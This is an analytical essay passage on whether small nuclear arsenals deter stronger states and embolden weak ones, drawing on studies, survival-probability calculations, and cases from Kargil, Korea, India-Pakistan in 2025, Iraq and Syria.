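Other countries can guarantee a deal only if they are willing to accept losses to defend it. Colin Kahl, an Obama official, told Pauly that Iran had expected the other parties to restrain Washington. They objected when Trump withdrew, but their companies valued access to the American market more than trade with Iran. Protecting a state from attack would require far greater sacrifices, and Monteiro argues that in a unipolar world no other state is strong enough to do it.

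Paying the weak state in advance would make it less dependent on future presidents. In the worked example, a single payment of 170 on the day it disarmed would be enough, since staying unarmed is already worth 100. But if the money came first, the weak state could keep it and build a bomb anyway. Trading small concessions in stages reduces that risk. Under an interim agreement in November 2013, Iran limited its enrichment and diluted some of its uranium while gaining access to $7 billion of frozen assets over the following months. However, money does not protect a government from being bombed or overthrown after it disarms.

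The weak state can also insist on steps that it could reverse. Perkovich describes the monitored enrichment that Iran kept in 2015 as its leverage against anyone who broke the deal. In the worked example, this keeps the price at 27. But Volpe's work on latency suggests that the closer a state stays to a bomb, the harder it is for others to believe its promise of restraint. The leverage also lasts only as long as the capacity survives. Iran used its centrifuges to put pressure on Washington after 2018, but bombing destroyed most of that leverage in 2025. North Korea could restart its plutonium plants when the Agreed Framework collapsed because the deal had frozen them without dismantling them.

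## Does a small nuclear arsenal cancel out a large gap in power?

A government that doubts American promises can rely on its own weapons if a few dozen can deter a country with thousands. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even ten might be enough. To disarm a small nuclear state, an attacker has to know how many warheads it has and where they all are, and be sure that nobody will move or fire them first. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and Waltz suggested that a weak state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies imagine more. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee the rest.

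According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, Waltz later wrote that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one" and that nuclear forces also make gaps in conventional strength matter less. But he did not expect nuclear weapons to turn a weak state into a great power, which also needs the wealth to maintain every other kind of force.

### Why armed forces leave weapons exposed

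Waltz assumed that weak states would protect their weapons because they have strong reasons to. In the 2003 edition of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, their debate in book form, Sagan replies that armed forces often fail to do what the national interest requires. They would rather buy missiles than shelters, and they resist unfamiliar missions. Officers who plan to strike first see little need for weapons that can survive a first strike. Military routines can reveal hidden units to enemy intelligence, and commanders tend to correct a weakness only after it has led to a failure.

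Sagan's evidence comes largely from the United States. In the 1950s, the plan for a crisis was to move American bombers to bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Regulations required the bases' facilities to be close together to save money on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation got the plan changed only by going over the heads of the bomber force's officers. One of the analysts, Albert Wohlstetter, warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a dependable deterrent would be "much harder to achieve in the 1960s than is generally believed". Navy leaders also resisted building missile submarines, which became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal.

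Sagan expects these problems to be worse in countries with weaker civilian control, but in North Korea military habit has favoured the arsenal's survival. Van Diepen (2026) points out in *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* that the country had an obsolete air force and many truck-mounted missiles when it acquired the bomb. It put most of its warheads on these missiles, which its army already knew and which were also its hardest weapons to find.

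Sagan also doubts that a few weapons always rule out a preventive attack. Senior American officers kept advocating war with the Soviet Union after its first nuclear test. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a strike on China, which had tested a bomb five years earlier. Political leaders rejected the idea both times, but Soviet leaders did so partly because the United States had put nuclear forces on alert.

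### Accuracy and sensors

Even a careful state may now struggle to protect a small nuclear force. Lieber and Press (2017), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. They conclude that a plausible attack could destroy as many as 200 silos.

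Such an attack would need several warheads for each silo. If each warhead independently has a 90 percent chance of success, two per silo still leave an 87 percent chance that at least one of the 200 missiles survives. Four per silo, or 800 in all, reduce that chance to 2 percent. Accuracy also makes it easier to use several warheads against one target. Reviewing Lieber and Press's research in *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) explains that in the past, a warhead that missed could destroy or deflect those arriving after it. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful and produce little fallout, so an attacker would kill fewer civilians.

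Most weak states would hide their missiles instead of putting them in silos. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made the search easier, and they modelled how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover. Ludvik objects that the results do not apply to countries as large as Russia or China, but that objection does not extend to North Korea. Even an attacker that can see a road must still distinguish a launcher from other trucks and hit it before it moves.

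The evidence about submarines dates from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Outsiders don't know how well it could track modern ones because that information is secret.

The 2026 war on Iran gives some evidence about whether mobile missiles can survive air attack. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* reports that Iran had dispersed its launchers and underground depots so widely that American and Israeli aircraft could not destroy them all. Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads, so the attackers could tolerate missing some.

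### The odds that one weapon survives

If a first strike has probability d of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n weapons survives is 1 − dⁿ. With 20 weapons and a d of 0.9, that chance is 88 percent. With a d of 0.99, it is 18 percent for 20 weapons and 63 percent for 100.

Missile defence reduces the odds further. If the defence stops each surviving missile with probability m, the chance that at least one gets through is:

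1 − [1 − (1 − d) × (1 − m)]ⁿ

The table gives that chance for three sizes of arsenal. The middle one is close to most estimates of North Korea's.

| Weapons | Chance that the first strike destroys each one | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 60 | 90% | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 60 | 99% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
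| 100 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 39% | 10% |

The formula treats each weapon as a separate target. If a state keeps 60 warheads in five bunkers, the attacker has only five targets. If each strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying its bunker, the chance that any warheads survive is 41 percent.

Assuming that each weapon's survival is independent of the others' also favors the weaker state, because one spy or one cyberattack on the command network could expose or disable many weapons at once. In an extreme case, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding every weapon and a 10 percent chance of finding none. Each weapon still has a 90 percent chance of destruction, but the chance that any survives is 10 percent, whether the state has 20 or 1,000. A state guards against this by hiding its weapons in different ways, so that one breakthrough, perhaps made with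 AI, does not reveal them all.

### How small a chance deters

A state may decide not to attack even if it would probably succeed. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, estimates that one 300-kiloton bomb over central London on a working day would kill about 240,000 people instantly. If one such explosion would do fifty times as much harm as victory is worth, as in the earlier calculation, attacking is not worthwhile once the chance of retaliation exceeds 2 percent. By that standard, every force in the table would deter an attack except the 20 weapons that face both a 99 percent effective strike and a 90 percent effective defence. The attacker's planners also can't be sure of their figures, since nobody has ever tried to disarm a nuclear state.

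That calculation assumes that the attacker will be safe if it does nothing. Suppose a war has begun and the attacker thinks the weak state will fire all 20 of its weapons with probability r. Ignoring missile defence, waiting leads to an expected 20 × r explosions. If d is 0.9, striking first leaves two weapons on average, so even if the weak state fires every weapon it has left, striking leads to fewer expected explosions than waiting once r exceeds 10 percent. If d is 0.99, that threshold falls to 1 percent. The arsenal can therefore give the attacker a reason to strike first during a war, even if it deters an attack in peacetime.

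Ludvik notes that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has yet ended in a disarming attack. But he credits much of this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, so the record does not prove that the small arsenals were enough to prevent an attack.

### Posture, superiority and threats

Vipin Narang argued in a 2013 article that a state's plans for using its weapons affect deterrence as much as possession does. He sorted the smaller nuclear powers into three groups:

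- States with a catalytic posture use the prospect of nuclear escalation to bring in a protector, as South Africa did.
- States that rely on assured retaliation, including China and India, plan to respond to a nuclear attack.
- States that rely on asymmetric escalation threaten to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack is going badly for them, as France did in the Cold War and Pakistan has since 1998.

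Narang compared how often these states became involved in armed disputes and found that only asymmetric escalation clearly deterred conventional attacks. Israel's undeclared weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973. However, the result depends heavily on two countries, France and Pakistan, and France also had NATO allies. India's air strikes on Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 show that even asymmetric escalation does not prevent limited attacks. NK Insider's *When the U.S. steps in, North Korea listens and learns* puts North Korea in the same group as Pakistan.

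Also in 2013, Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its aims slightly more than half the time, and the side with the smaller one about one time in six. Kroenig argues that a crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more of them. By this reasoning, a weak state might deter an invasion and still lose most confrontations. But the study's 52 observations come from counting each state against each opponent in the 20 crises, so they are not independent.

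Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of coercive threats found that nuclear-armed states had no advantage. Their threats succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. Waltz had expected nuclear blackmail to fail unless the state making the threat had already invested heavily in the dispute, as the United States had in Korea by 1953. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) observes that the American arsenal did not make Iran give in, although the United States went to war with the country twice in about a year.

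### North Korea's missiles and American defences

Van Diepen estimates that North Korea has at least ten intercontinental missiles, all carried on trucks, which are very likely to survive an attack once they leave their bases. It also has several hundred shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and more than 200 launchers for them. An attacker would have to treat every launcher as possibly nuclear, so the conventionally armed missiles serve as the dummies Waltz described. North Korea has not yet deployed ballistic-missile submarines.

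A surprise attack before the trucks dispersed would be more likely to succeed. But according to the Cato Institute, the United States probably does not know where all of North Korea's nuclear facilities are, and many may be too deep to reach. The arsenal is also growing. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, reports that the country can make enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year. At those rates, going from 60 weapons to 100 would take two to six years.

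American missile defence was designed to stop an arsenal of roughly this size. By 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and slightly more than half of their intercept tests had succeeded. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting and the United States fires four at each of ten missiles, it has a 52 percent chance of stopping them all. Against 20 missiles it can fire only about two at each, and the chance of stopping them all falls below 1 percent. Decoys, or a flaw shared by all the interceptors, would lower these chances.

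These interceptors do not protect Seoul or Tokyo. Other systems defend against shorter-range missiles, but North Korea has far more of those to fire.

American planners appear to take North Korea's nuclear arsenal seriously. In May 2022 the command responsible for American nuclear operations held its first deterrence symposium on North Korea, according to ROK-US Policy Brief's *The Strategic Implications of Recent Iran Developments* (2025). It had previously held such symposiums only on Russia and China.

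### Automatic launch

North Korea's September 2022 law allows the country to use nuclear weapons first if an attack on its leaders seems imminent. It also requires an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. North Korea has since written its nuclear status and rules of command into its constitution, according to Han.

The law doesn't explain how an automatic strike would work, but officers would probably need advance authority to fire without hearing from Kim. Robert Kelly, a political scientist at Pusan National University, argues that the 50 new nuclear-capable rocket launchers North Korea presented in February 2026 will push it towards delegating that authority. South Korea's defence ministry says launchers of this calibre are already near the border (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026).

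Delegating launch authority makes retaliation more certain if Kim dies, but it conflicts with two of Waltz's own requirements for a deterrent force. The force should not have to fire early to survive, in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody should be able to fire it by accident or without permission. A commander who loses contact with Pyongyang during a conventional war might wrongly conclude that Kim is dead.

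The United States and South Korea threaten that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South would "result in the end of that regime". Bennett (2026) argues in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* that the Iran war casts doubt on their ability to carry out this threat. On the first day, the United States hit about 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, with unprecedented intelligence about where Iran's leaders were. They killed many senior figures, but the government survived. Bennett thinks intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good.

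The comparison between Iran and North Korea has limits. Washington could answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, which it did not use against Iran. Iran also had a procedure for replacing its supreme leader, while North Korea's government depends on one family. Khamenei did not survive, so the survival of Iran's institutions may give Kim little comfort. The war is stronger evidence that Washington cannot count on killing the leadership to prevent retaliation.

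### Invasion, sanctions and covert action

No state has tried to conquer a nuclear-armed state, but several have attacked territory that one held. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Neither attack threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed state, so a nuclear response would have been out of proportion to the loss.

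Most nuclear-armed states also have strong armies or allies, so even the absence of invasions is not due to nuclear weapons alone. Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran Caracas Why Not Pyongyang* examines why Trump used force against Iran and Venezuela but not North Korea. It cites North Korea's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but also South Korea's opposition to war and Trump's greater restraint in his first term.

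Sanctions are harder to deter, because a threat to destroy Seoul over a blocked shipment of coal would not be believable. In 2017 the UN Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests by banning its exports of coal, iron and textiles and limiting its oil imports. By 2018 the country's foreign trade had fallen to less than half its 2016 level. Russia and China have since done more to relieve the pressure than any nuclear threat has. In 2024, for example, Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

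North Korea's nuclear arsenal has not stopped American covert operations against it. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Barack Obama had ordered cyber and electronic sabotage of the country's missile programme. In 2025 it reported that American navy commandos had landed in North Korea in 2019, more than twelve years after the country's first nuclear test, to plant a listening device. The commandos killed the crew of a small boat that came upon them, then left without planting the device.

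## Do weak nuclear states become bolder in smaller conflicts?

A weak state that no longer fears invasion may decide it can risk provoking its enemies. It could arm rebels, shell an island or seize a strip of disputed land, and count on its nuclear weapons to keep the response small. Scholars disagree about whether this happens, and about which side nuclear weapons should be expected to make bolder.

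### The stability-instability paradox

In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a stable nuclear balance can make smaller wars more likely. If two states can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, neither has reason to start a nuclear war. That makes a threat to answer a border attack with nuclear weapons hard to believe, so the border attack looks safer. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1980s but warned against taking it too far, since no government can be sure that a limited war will stay limited.

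NATO governments worried about this problem during the Cold War. They thought the Soviet army was stronger than theirs, and the United States was unlikely to invite its own destruction to save West Germany. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) describes how Washington responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, along with short-range nuclear weapons that NATO would have to fire or lose if the Soviets advanced. A formal model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the reasoning behind this policy. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

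Kapur argues that the logic reverses when the weaker state is the one that wants to change the border. Pakistan wants Indian-held Kashmir, but India would win a long conventional war. If nuclear escalation were very unlikely, India could answer any Pakistani attack with a full-scale invasion, and Pakistan would have to be careful. Pakistan can take risks only because a full-scale war might turn nuclear, which deters India from starting one. The danger also brings in outsiders, who may press for a better settlement than Pakistan could get alone.

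An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the stronger state would gain 30 from a full-scale conventional war. That war is worth fighting only if the chance of it turning nuclear is below 3 percent. The weaker state would gain 10 from seizing a strip of land if the stronger state didn't invade in return, so the seizure is worthwhile only if the chance of a small fight turning nuclear is below 1 percent. A weak state is therefore boldest when a small fight is unlikely to turn nuclear but the risk in a full-scale war is high enough to deter the stronger state from invading.

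| Who wants to change the border? | Full-scale war very unlikely to turn nuclear | Full-scale war might well turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger state (the Soviet Union, as NATO saw it) | It can attack | Deterred |
| The weaker state (Pakistan) | Cautious, because it would face invasion | It can make limited attacks |

The risk of escalation can also work against the weaker state, because it makes any fight more dangerous for both sides. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, which also uses a formal model, finds that this risk can raise or lower the amount a state must spend on conventional forces to deter an attack.

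### Why two statistical studies disagree

Rauchhaus compared pairs of countries year by year in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). War was much less likely when both countries had nuclear weapons, but they took more risks in smaller disputes, as Snyder would expect. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war, nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict. Rauchhaus's results had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In a 2013 summary of their work, Bell and Miller said a computational error had inflated that effect by a factor of several million.

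The underlying problem is that there are few cases. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, reports that Rauchhaus's data contain no wars in 805 observations of two nuclear states and 62 wars in 454,814 observations of other pairs. At the rate for other pairs, the expected number of wars in 805 observations is only 0.11, so there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

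When one group has no wars, the best-fitting estimate of the effect is infinite, and any finite number a computer program reports only reflects where it stopped searching. Bell and Miller therefore used a standard correction, which in the simplest case adds half an observation to each category. But half a war in 806 observations is about four and a half times the rate for other pairs, so nuclear weapons would appear to make war more likely, even though the data contain no war between nuclear states. Rainey's *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2017) also shows that the correction often builds in stronger assumptions than researchers realise and makes the results look more precise than they should.

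The result also depends on how researchers classify the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. Kapur counts more than 1,000 battle deaths, which meets the usual threshold for a war. If Kargil is counted as a war, the rate would be one in 805 observations, about nine times the rate for other pairs. That would not mean that nuclear weapons cause wars, because countries that build them tend to have dangerous enemies already, while most of the other pairs, such as Bolivia and Denmark, had no reason to fight.

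Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons. They think this is because nuclear states expand their interests, not because the weapons shield them while they attack stronger countries. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a later reanalysis, finds that this result depends on including every possible pair of countries and on treating very different pairs as comparable. Other methods weaken the evidence that nuclear states start more conflicts, but not the evidence that they are attacked less often.

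These studies left out indirect conflict, which may be the kind that matters most. Atwell and Logan (2026) added it to the data in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* and found significantly more of it between nuclear states. But the Soviet Union and the United States account for many of the years in which two nuclear states faced each other, and neither was weak. Case histories are more useful here than averages because only Pakistan and North Korea clearly have nuclear weapons but weaker conventional forces than their main enemy.

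### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Early the next year, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. India increased its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and fought its way uphill, mostly above 15,000 feet. Pakistan withdrew in July under an arrangement the United States brokered.

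Kapur's best evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan comes from interviews in 2004. Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said that Pakistan had felt "much less threatened" since it openly acquired nuclear weapons, and that the risk of a conflict escalating had deterred India. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, recalled that army officers thought India could not respond to the insurgency in Kashmir with conventional war "because we had nuclear deterrence". But Bhutto was out of office during the Kargil conflict, so her account is better evidence about Pakistan's support for the insurgents from 1989 than about Kargil. Both were speaking several years after the events, and Jilani had an interest in showing that the weapons had been useful.

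War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the usual view that nuclear weapons led Pakistan to launch the Kargil operation, and warns against applying that view to North Korea. Pakistan had reasons that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It held the high ground and expected, wrongly, that other governments would support it. It had also fought India for Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had the bomb. The article counts only one other case in which the forces of two nuclear states fought each other, the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969. There should have been more such cases if nuclear weapons reliably made states reckless.

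The evidence that nuclear weapons limited India's response is somewhat stronger. In 1965 India answered an attack on Kashmir by invading Pakistan elsewhere. In 1999 it ruled out a wider war, even though fighting on easier ground would have spared its soldiers the uphill assaults at Kargil. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation, while CISAC's *Conditional restraint* denies that Kargil is a case of nuclear deterrence. India was gaining ground without crossing the Line of Control, and its restraint won it diplomatic support, so it might have held back even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons probably contributed to both Pakistan's gamble and India's restraint, but they were not the only cause of either.

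Kargil also made India bolder. Its former army chief, V.P. Malik, told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, "India could do something similar". After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India massed about 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 wanted men and stop militants crossing into Kashmir. Pakistan banned two militant groups but handed over nobody, and India began withdrawing its troops in October 2002 without having attacked. Kapur notes that violence later declined, which fits his theory if Pakistan had come to expect retaliation, but he acknowledges that international pressure also contributed.

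### The Cheonan and Yeonpyeong, 2010

On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. A South Korean-led investigation with foreign experts concluded that a North Korean submarine had torpedoed the ship, which North Korea denied. South Korea cut off most trade but did not retaliate militarily. On 23 November North Korea openly shelled the nearby island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean artillery fired back.

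North Korea had tested two nuclear devices by 2010, but its behaviour that year was not new. In 1968 its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with 31 people on board, and in 1987 its agents blew up a South Korean airliner, killing 115. The attacks of 2010 also had more immediate causes. South Korean ships had badly damaged a North Korean patrol boat in November 2009, and Kim Jong Il was preparing to hand power to his son, who may have needed to look strong. North Korea's arsenal grew in the decade after 2010, but the country carried out no attack on the South as deadly as the sinking of the warship Cheonan.

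Fear of escalation did limit South Korea's response. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary at the time, wrote in a memoir that South Korea's original plan to retaliate for Yeonpyeong involved aircraft as well as artillery. The Americans thought it disproportionate and spent days talking Seoul out of it. North Korea's nuclear weapons probably don't explain this restraint, since nobody knew whether it could deliver one, while its artillery could certainly hit Seoul. After the Cheonan sinking, North Korea's denial also helped limit the response, because investigators took nearly two months to publish their case.

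North Korea's 2010 attacks are weak evidence that nuclear weapons embolden weak states, because North Korea already had another way to make a larger war intolerable. They do show that a weak state can carry out limited attacks if it has some way of doing that.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed more than two dozen people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it said militants used, and Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft. The fighting then spread to air bases on both sides. Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* notes that missiles and drones had not struck military facilities in both countries' heartlands since the 1971 war. A ceasefire on 10 May ended the fighting.

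This time the stronger state took the more visible risks. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* explains the crisis through the stability-instability paradox, which fits India fairly well, since India evidently believed it could strike Pakistan without causing a nuclear war. India had not used force after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, but it sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site inside Pakistan in 2019 and went much further in 2025. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal grew over these years, but it protected the country from fewer kinds of attack.

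Whether nuclear weapons encouraged the original attack depends on Pakistan's role in it, which the two governments dispute. If Pakistan sponsored the gunmen, the attack fits a practice that Bhutto dated to 1989 and counts against Kapur's expectation that Pakistan would become more cautious as India became more ready to retaliate.

Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the war short and limited, and neither army invaded. BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* describes Pakistan's "dual signals": it retaliated with conventional forces while announcing a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. A 2025 South Asian Voices analysis calls the nuclear signalling muted compared with 2019, when India reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine. The announcement may still have influenced Washington,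 which helped arrange the ceasefire, though India insists that the two armies settled it between themselves.

### Protecting an ally next to a small nuclear power

A dominant state with an ally in this position has to decide how much retaliation to support. It usually has less at stake in a border clash than the ally does. In the earlier example, the stronger side would gain 30 from a full-scale war and would fight if the chance of nuclear escalation was below 3 percent. If the dominant state would gain only 10 but would suffer just as much from a nuclear war, it would fight only if the chance was below 1 percent. When the chance is between 1 and 3 percent, the ally wants to hit back and its protector does not, which resembles the disagreement between Seoul and Washington in 2010. If the protector always holds the ally back, the weak state learns that small attacks carry little risk, and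 the ally has another reason to want its own bomb.

After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island in 2010, South Korea gave its commanders more freedom to return fire, and in 2013 it agreed with the United States on a joint plan for responding to limited attacks. Such plans make the threat of retaliation more believable, but they work only if North Korea can tell a limited reprisal from the start of a war to destroy its government. South Korea's open preparations to kill Kim may deter a nuclear attack, but together with North Korea's law on automatic retaliation, they make the two harder to tell apart and smaller clashes more dangerous.

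To restrain a weak state that wants to change borders, Kapur recommends arms control and confidence-building measures, the opposite of NATO's Cold War policy. These make escalation less likely, so the state can no longer rely on the fear of it for protection. This is risky in Korea because North Korea also fears attack, and a government that thinks its deterrent is weakening may build more weapons or threaten to fire them sooner. Kapur also recommends settling the territorial dispute, which would remove the motive for aggression. In Korea, that dispute is over the western sea border, where both of the 2010 attacks took place and which Kim Jong Un said in 2024 he did not recognise.

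The United States would also find it harder to end a Korean crisis than an Indian-Pakistani one. Yusuf, in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, examines how Washington has managed crises in South Asia, where both governments wanted its support and neither was at war with it. North Korea regards the United States as its main enemy, so someone else would have to mediate. China is the obvious candidate, and Gates thought it had urged Pyongyang to show restraint in 2010.

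## Can chemical, biological, cyber or conventional weapons do the same job?

North Korea's artillery threatened Seoul long before its nuclear weapons did. If other weapons can threaten enough damage to deter an attacker, a weak state may not need the bomb, and it can avoid the dangerous years of building one.

A substitute would have to match what a well-hidden nuclear missile offers. The harm it threatens has to be large and reasonably certain. Its owner has to be able to show that it works without losing the use of it, as a nuclear test does. Enough of it has to survive the opening attack, and the victim has to know who is responsible, because a punishment that nobody can trace carries no message. The main candidates compare roughly as follows:

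| Substitute | Size and certainty of harm | Can the owner reveal it? | Does it survive attack? | Is it clear who used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Local and variable | Yes, but a treaty bans them | Partly | Usually |
| Biological weapons | Possibly very large, but unpredictable | Yes, but a treaty bans them | Partly | Often not |
| Secret cyber access | Usually brief disruption | No, since the target can repair the flaw | Bombing yes, discovery no | Often disputed |
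| Artillery near Seoul | Large and fairly certain | It is already visible | For the first hours | Yes |
| Missiles | Moderate against good defences | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Allied armed groups | Depends on the group | Yes | Depends on the group | The sponsor can deny it |
| Closing the Strait of Hormuz | Very large, but mostly to other countries | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes |
| Long-range drones | Small for each drone | Yes | Largely | Usually |

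A weapon's power to deter depends mostly on how much harm it does. In the earlier calculation, a nuclear explosion did fifty times as much harm as victory was worth, so a 2 percent chance of one was enough to deter. A weapon that does half as much harm as victory is worth will reduce the attacker's gain but will not deter the attack, even if retaliation is certain.

### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

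In the 1980s, American officials began publicly calling chemical and biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb". Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested whether states treat them that way. In their data, which cover 1945 to 2000, 33 states pursued chemical weapons and 31 possessed them, while 16 pursued biological weapons and 11 possessed them. For each country and year, they estimated how having or seeking one kind of weapon changed the chance of starting to seek another.

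States tended to seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. After allowing for wealth, alliances and other factors, a state with chemical weapons was about 23 times as likely as one without them to start seeking nuclear weapons in a given year. But states that already had nuclear weapons almost never started chemical or biological programmes, and some gave up the ones they had. Horowitz and Narang took this as support for the popular idea that chemical and biological weapons can substitute for nuclear ones. But in their figures, chemical weapons did not satisfy states' desire for nuclear weapons. Substitution seemed to occur only in the other direction, which does not help a state looking for an alternative to the bomb.

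Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, also disputes that finding. Many entries in the data trace back to unverified American allegations, and a new check of the evidence removed 20 states from the list of those that pursued chemical weapons. The nuclear-armed states in the data had chemical weapons before they got the bomb, so they could not start seeking chemical weapons afterwards.

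When Poor Toulabi reran the analysis with the new data, having nuclear weapons no longer had a statistically clear effect on whether a state sought chemical or biological ones. Chemical and nuclear programmes were still correlated, though less strongly. Neither study found that poverty made a country more likely to seek any of the three.

At least one government, Iraq's, pursued biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. Iraqi officials said the programme was meant as a "stopgap measure" because a nuclear weapon would take so long. It employed about 100 people, compared with several thousand in the nuclear programme, and by the 1991 war it had produced little of military value. According to Poor Toulabi, only the American and Soviet biological programmes ever had both the aim and the means to cause casualties on a nuclear scale. Most of the others were small and secret, and a weapon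 cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. Governments now have more to lose by revealing such weapons, because treaties ban both chemical and biological ones.

### Iraq in 1991

The American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in January 1991 even though Iraq was known to have chemical weapons and to be willing to use them. Iraq had already used about 100,000 chemical munitions, mostly against Iran, and in April 1990 Saddam Hussein had threatened to burn half of Israel if Israel attacked.

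Iraq's chemical and biological weapons may have limited the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led team that searched Iraq for such weapons after the 2003 invasion reported that Saddam believed they had kept the coalition from going beyond Kuwait. George H. W. Bush gave other reasons for stopping: the UN had authorised only the liberation of Kuwait, Arab allies would have left the coalition, and American troops would have had to occupy Iraq. In 2003 American forces wore protective suits and marched on Baghdad even though they expected chemical attacks. By then, the belief that Saddam had such weapons had become an argument for invading.

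It is also unclear why Iraq did not use its chemical weapons in 1991. In a letter that January, Bush threatened the "strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that he had deliberately let Iraq think this might mean nuclear weapons, although Bush had decided against using them. Iraq set fire to the oil fields anyway, so the letter cannot fully explain why it held back its chemical weapons. Coalition troops had protective equipment and advanced quickly, which made chemical weapons less useful. Saddam may also have been saving them for an attack on his government, which never came.

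### Syria from 2013 to 2018

Syria built its chemical arsenal largely to offset Israel's nuclear one. The arsenal did not stop Israel from bombing the al-Kibar reactor in 2007 or carrying out repeated air strikes in Syria from 2013. In July 2012 a Syrian spokesman said the country would use chemical weapons only against foreign aggression, but the government used them on its own people during the civil war.

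Syria's chemical weapons nearly led to an American attack in 2013. After sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August, the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government avoided the bombing by joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declaring about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed.

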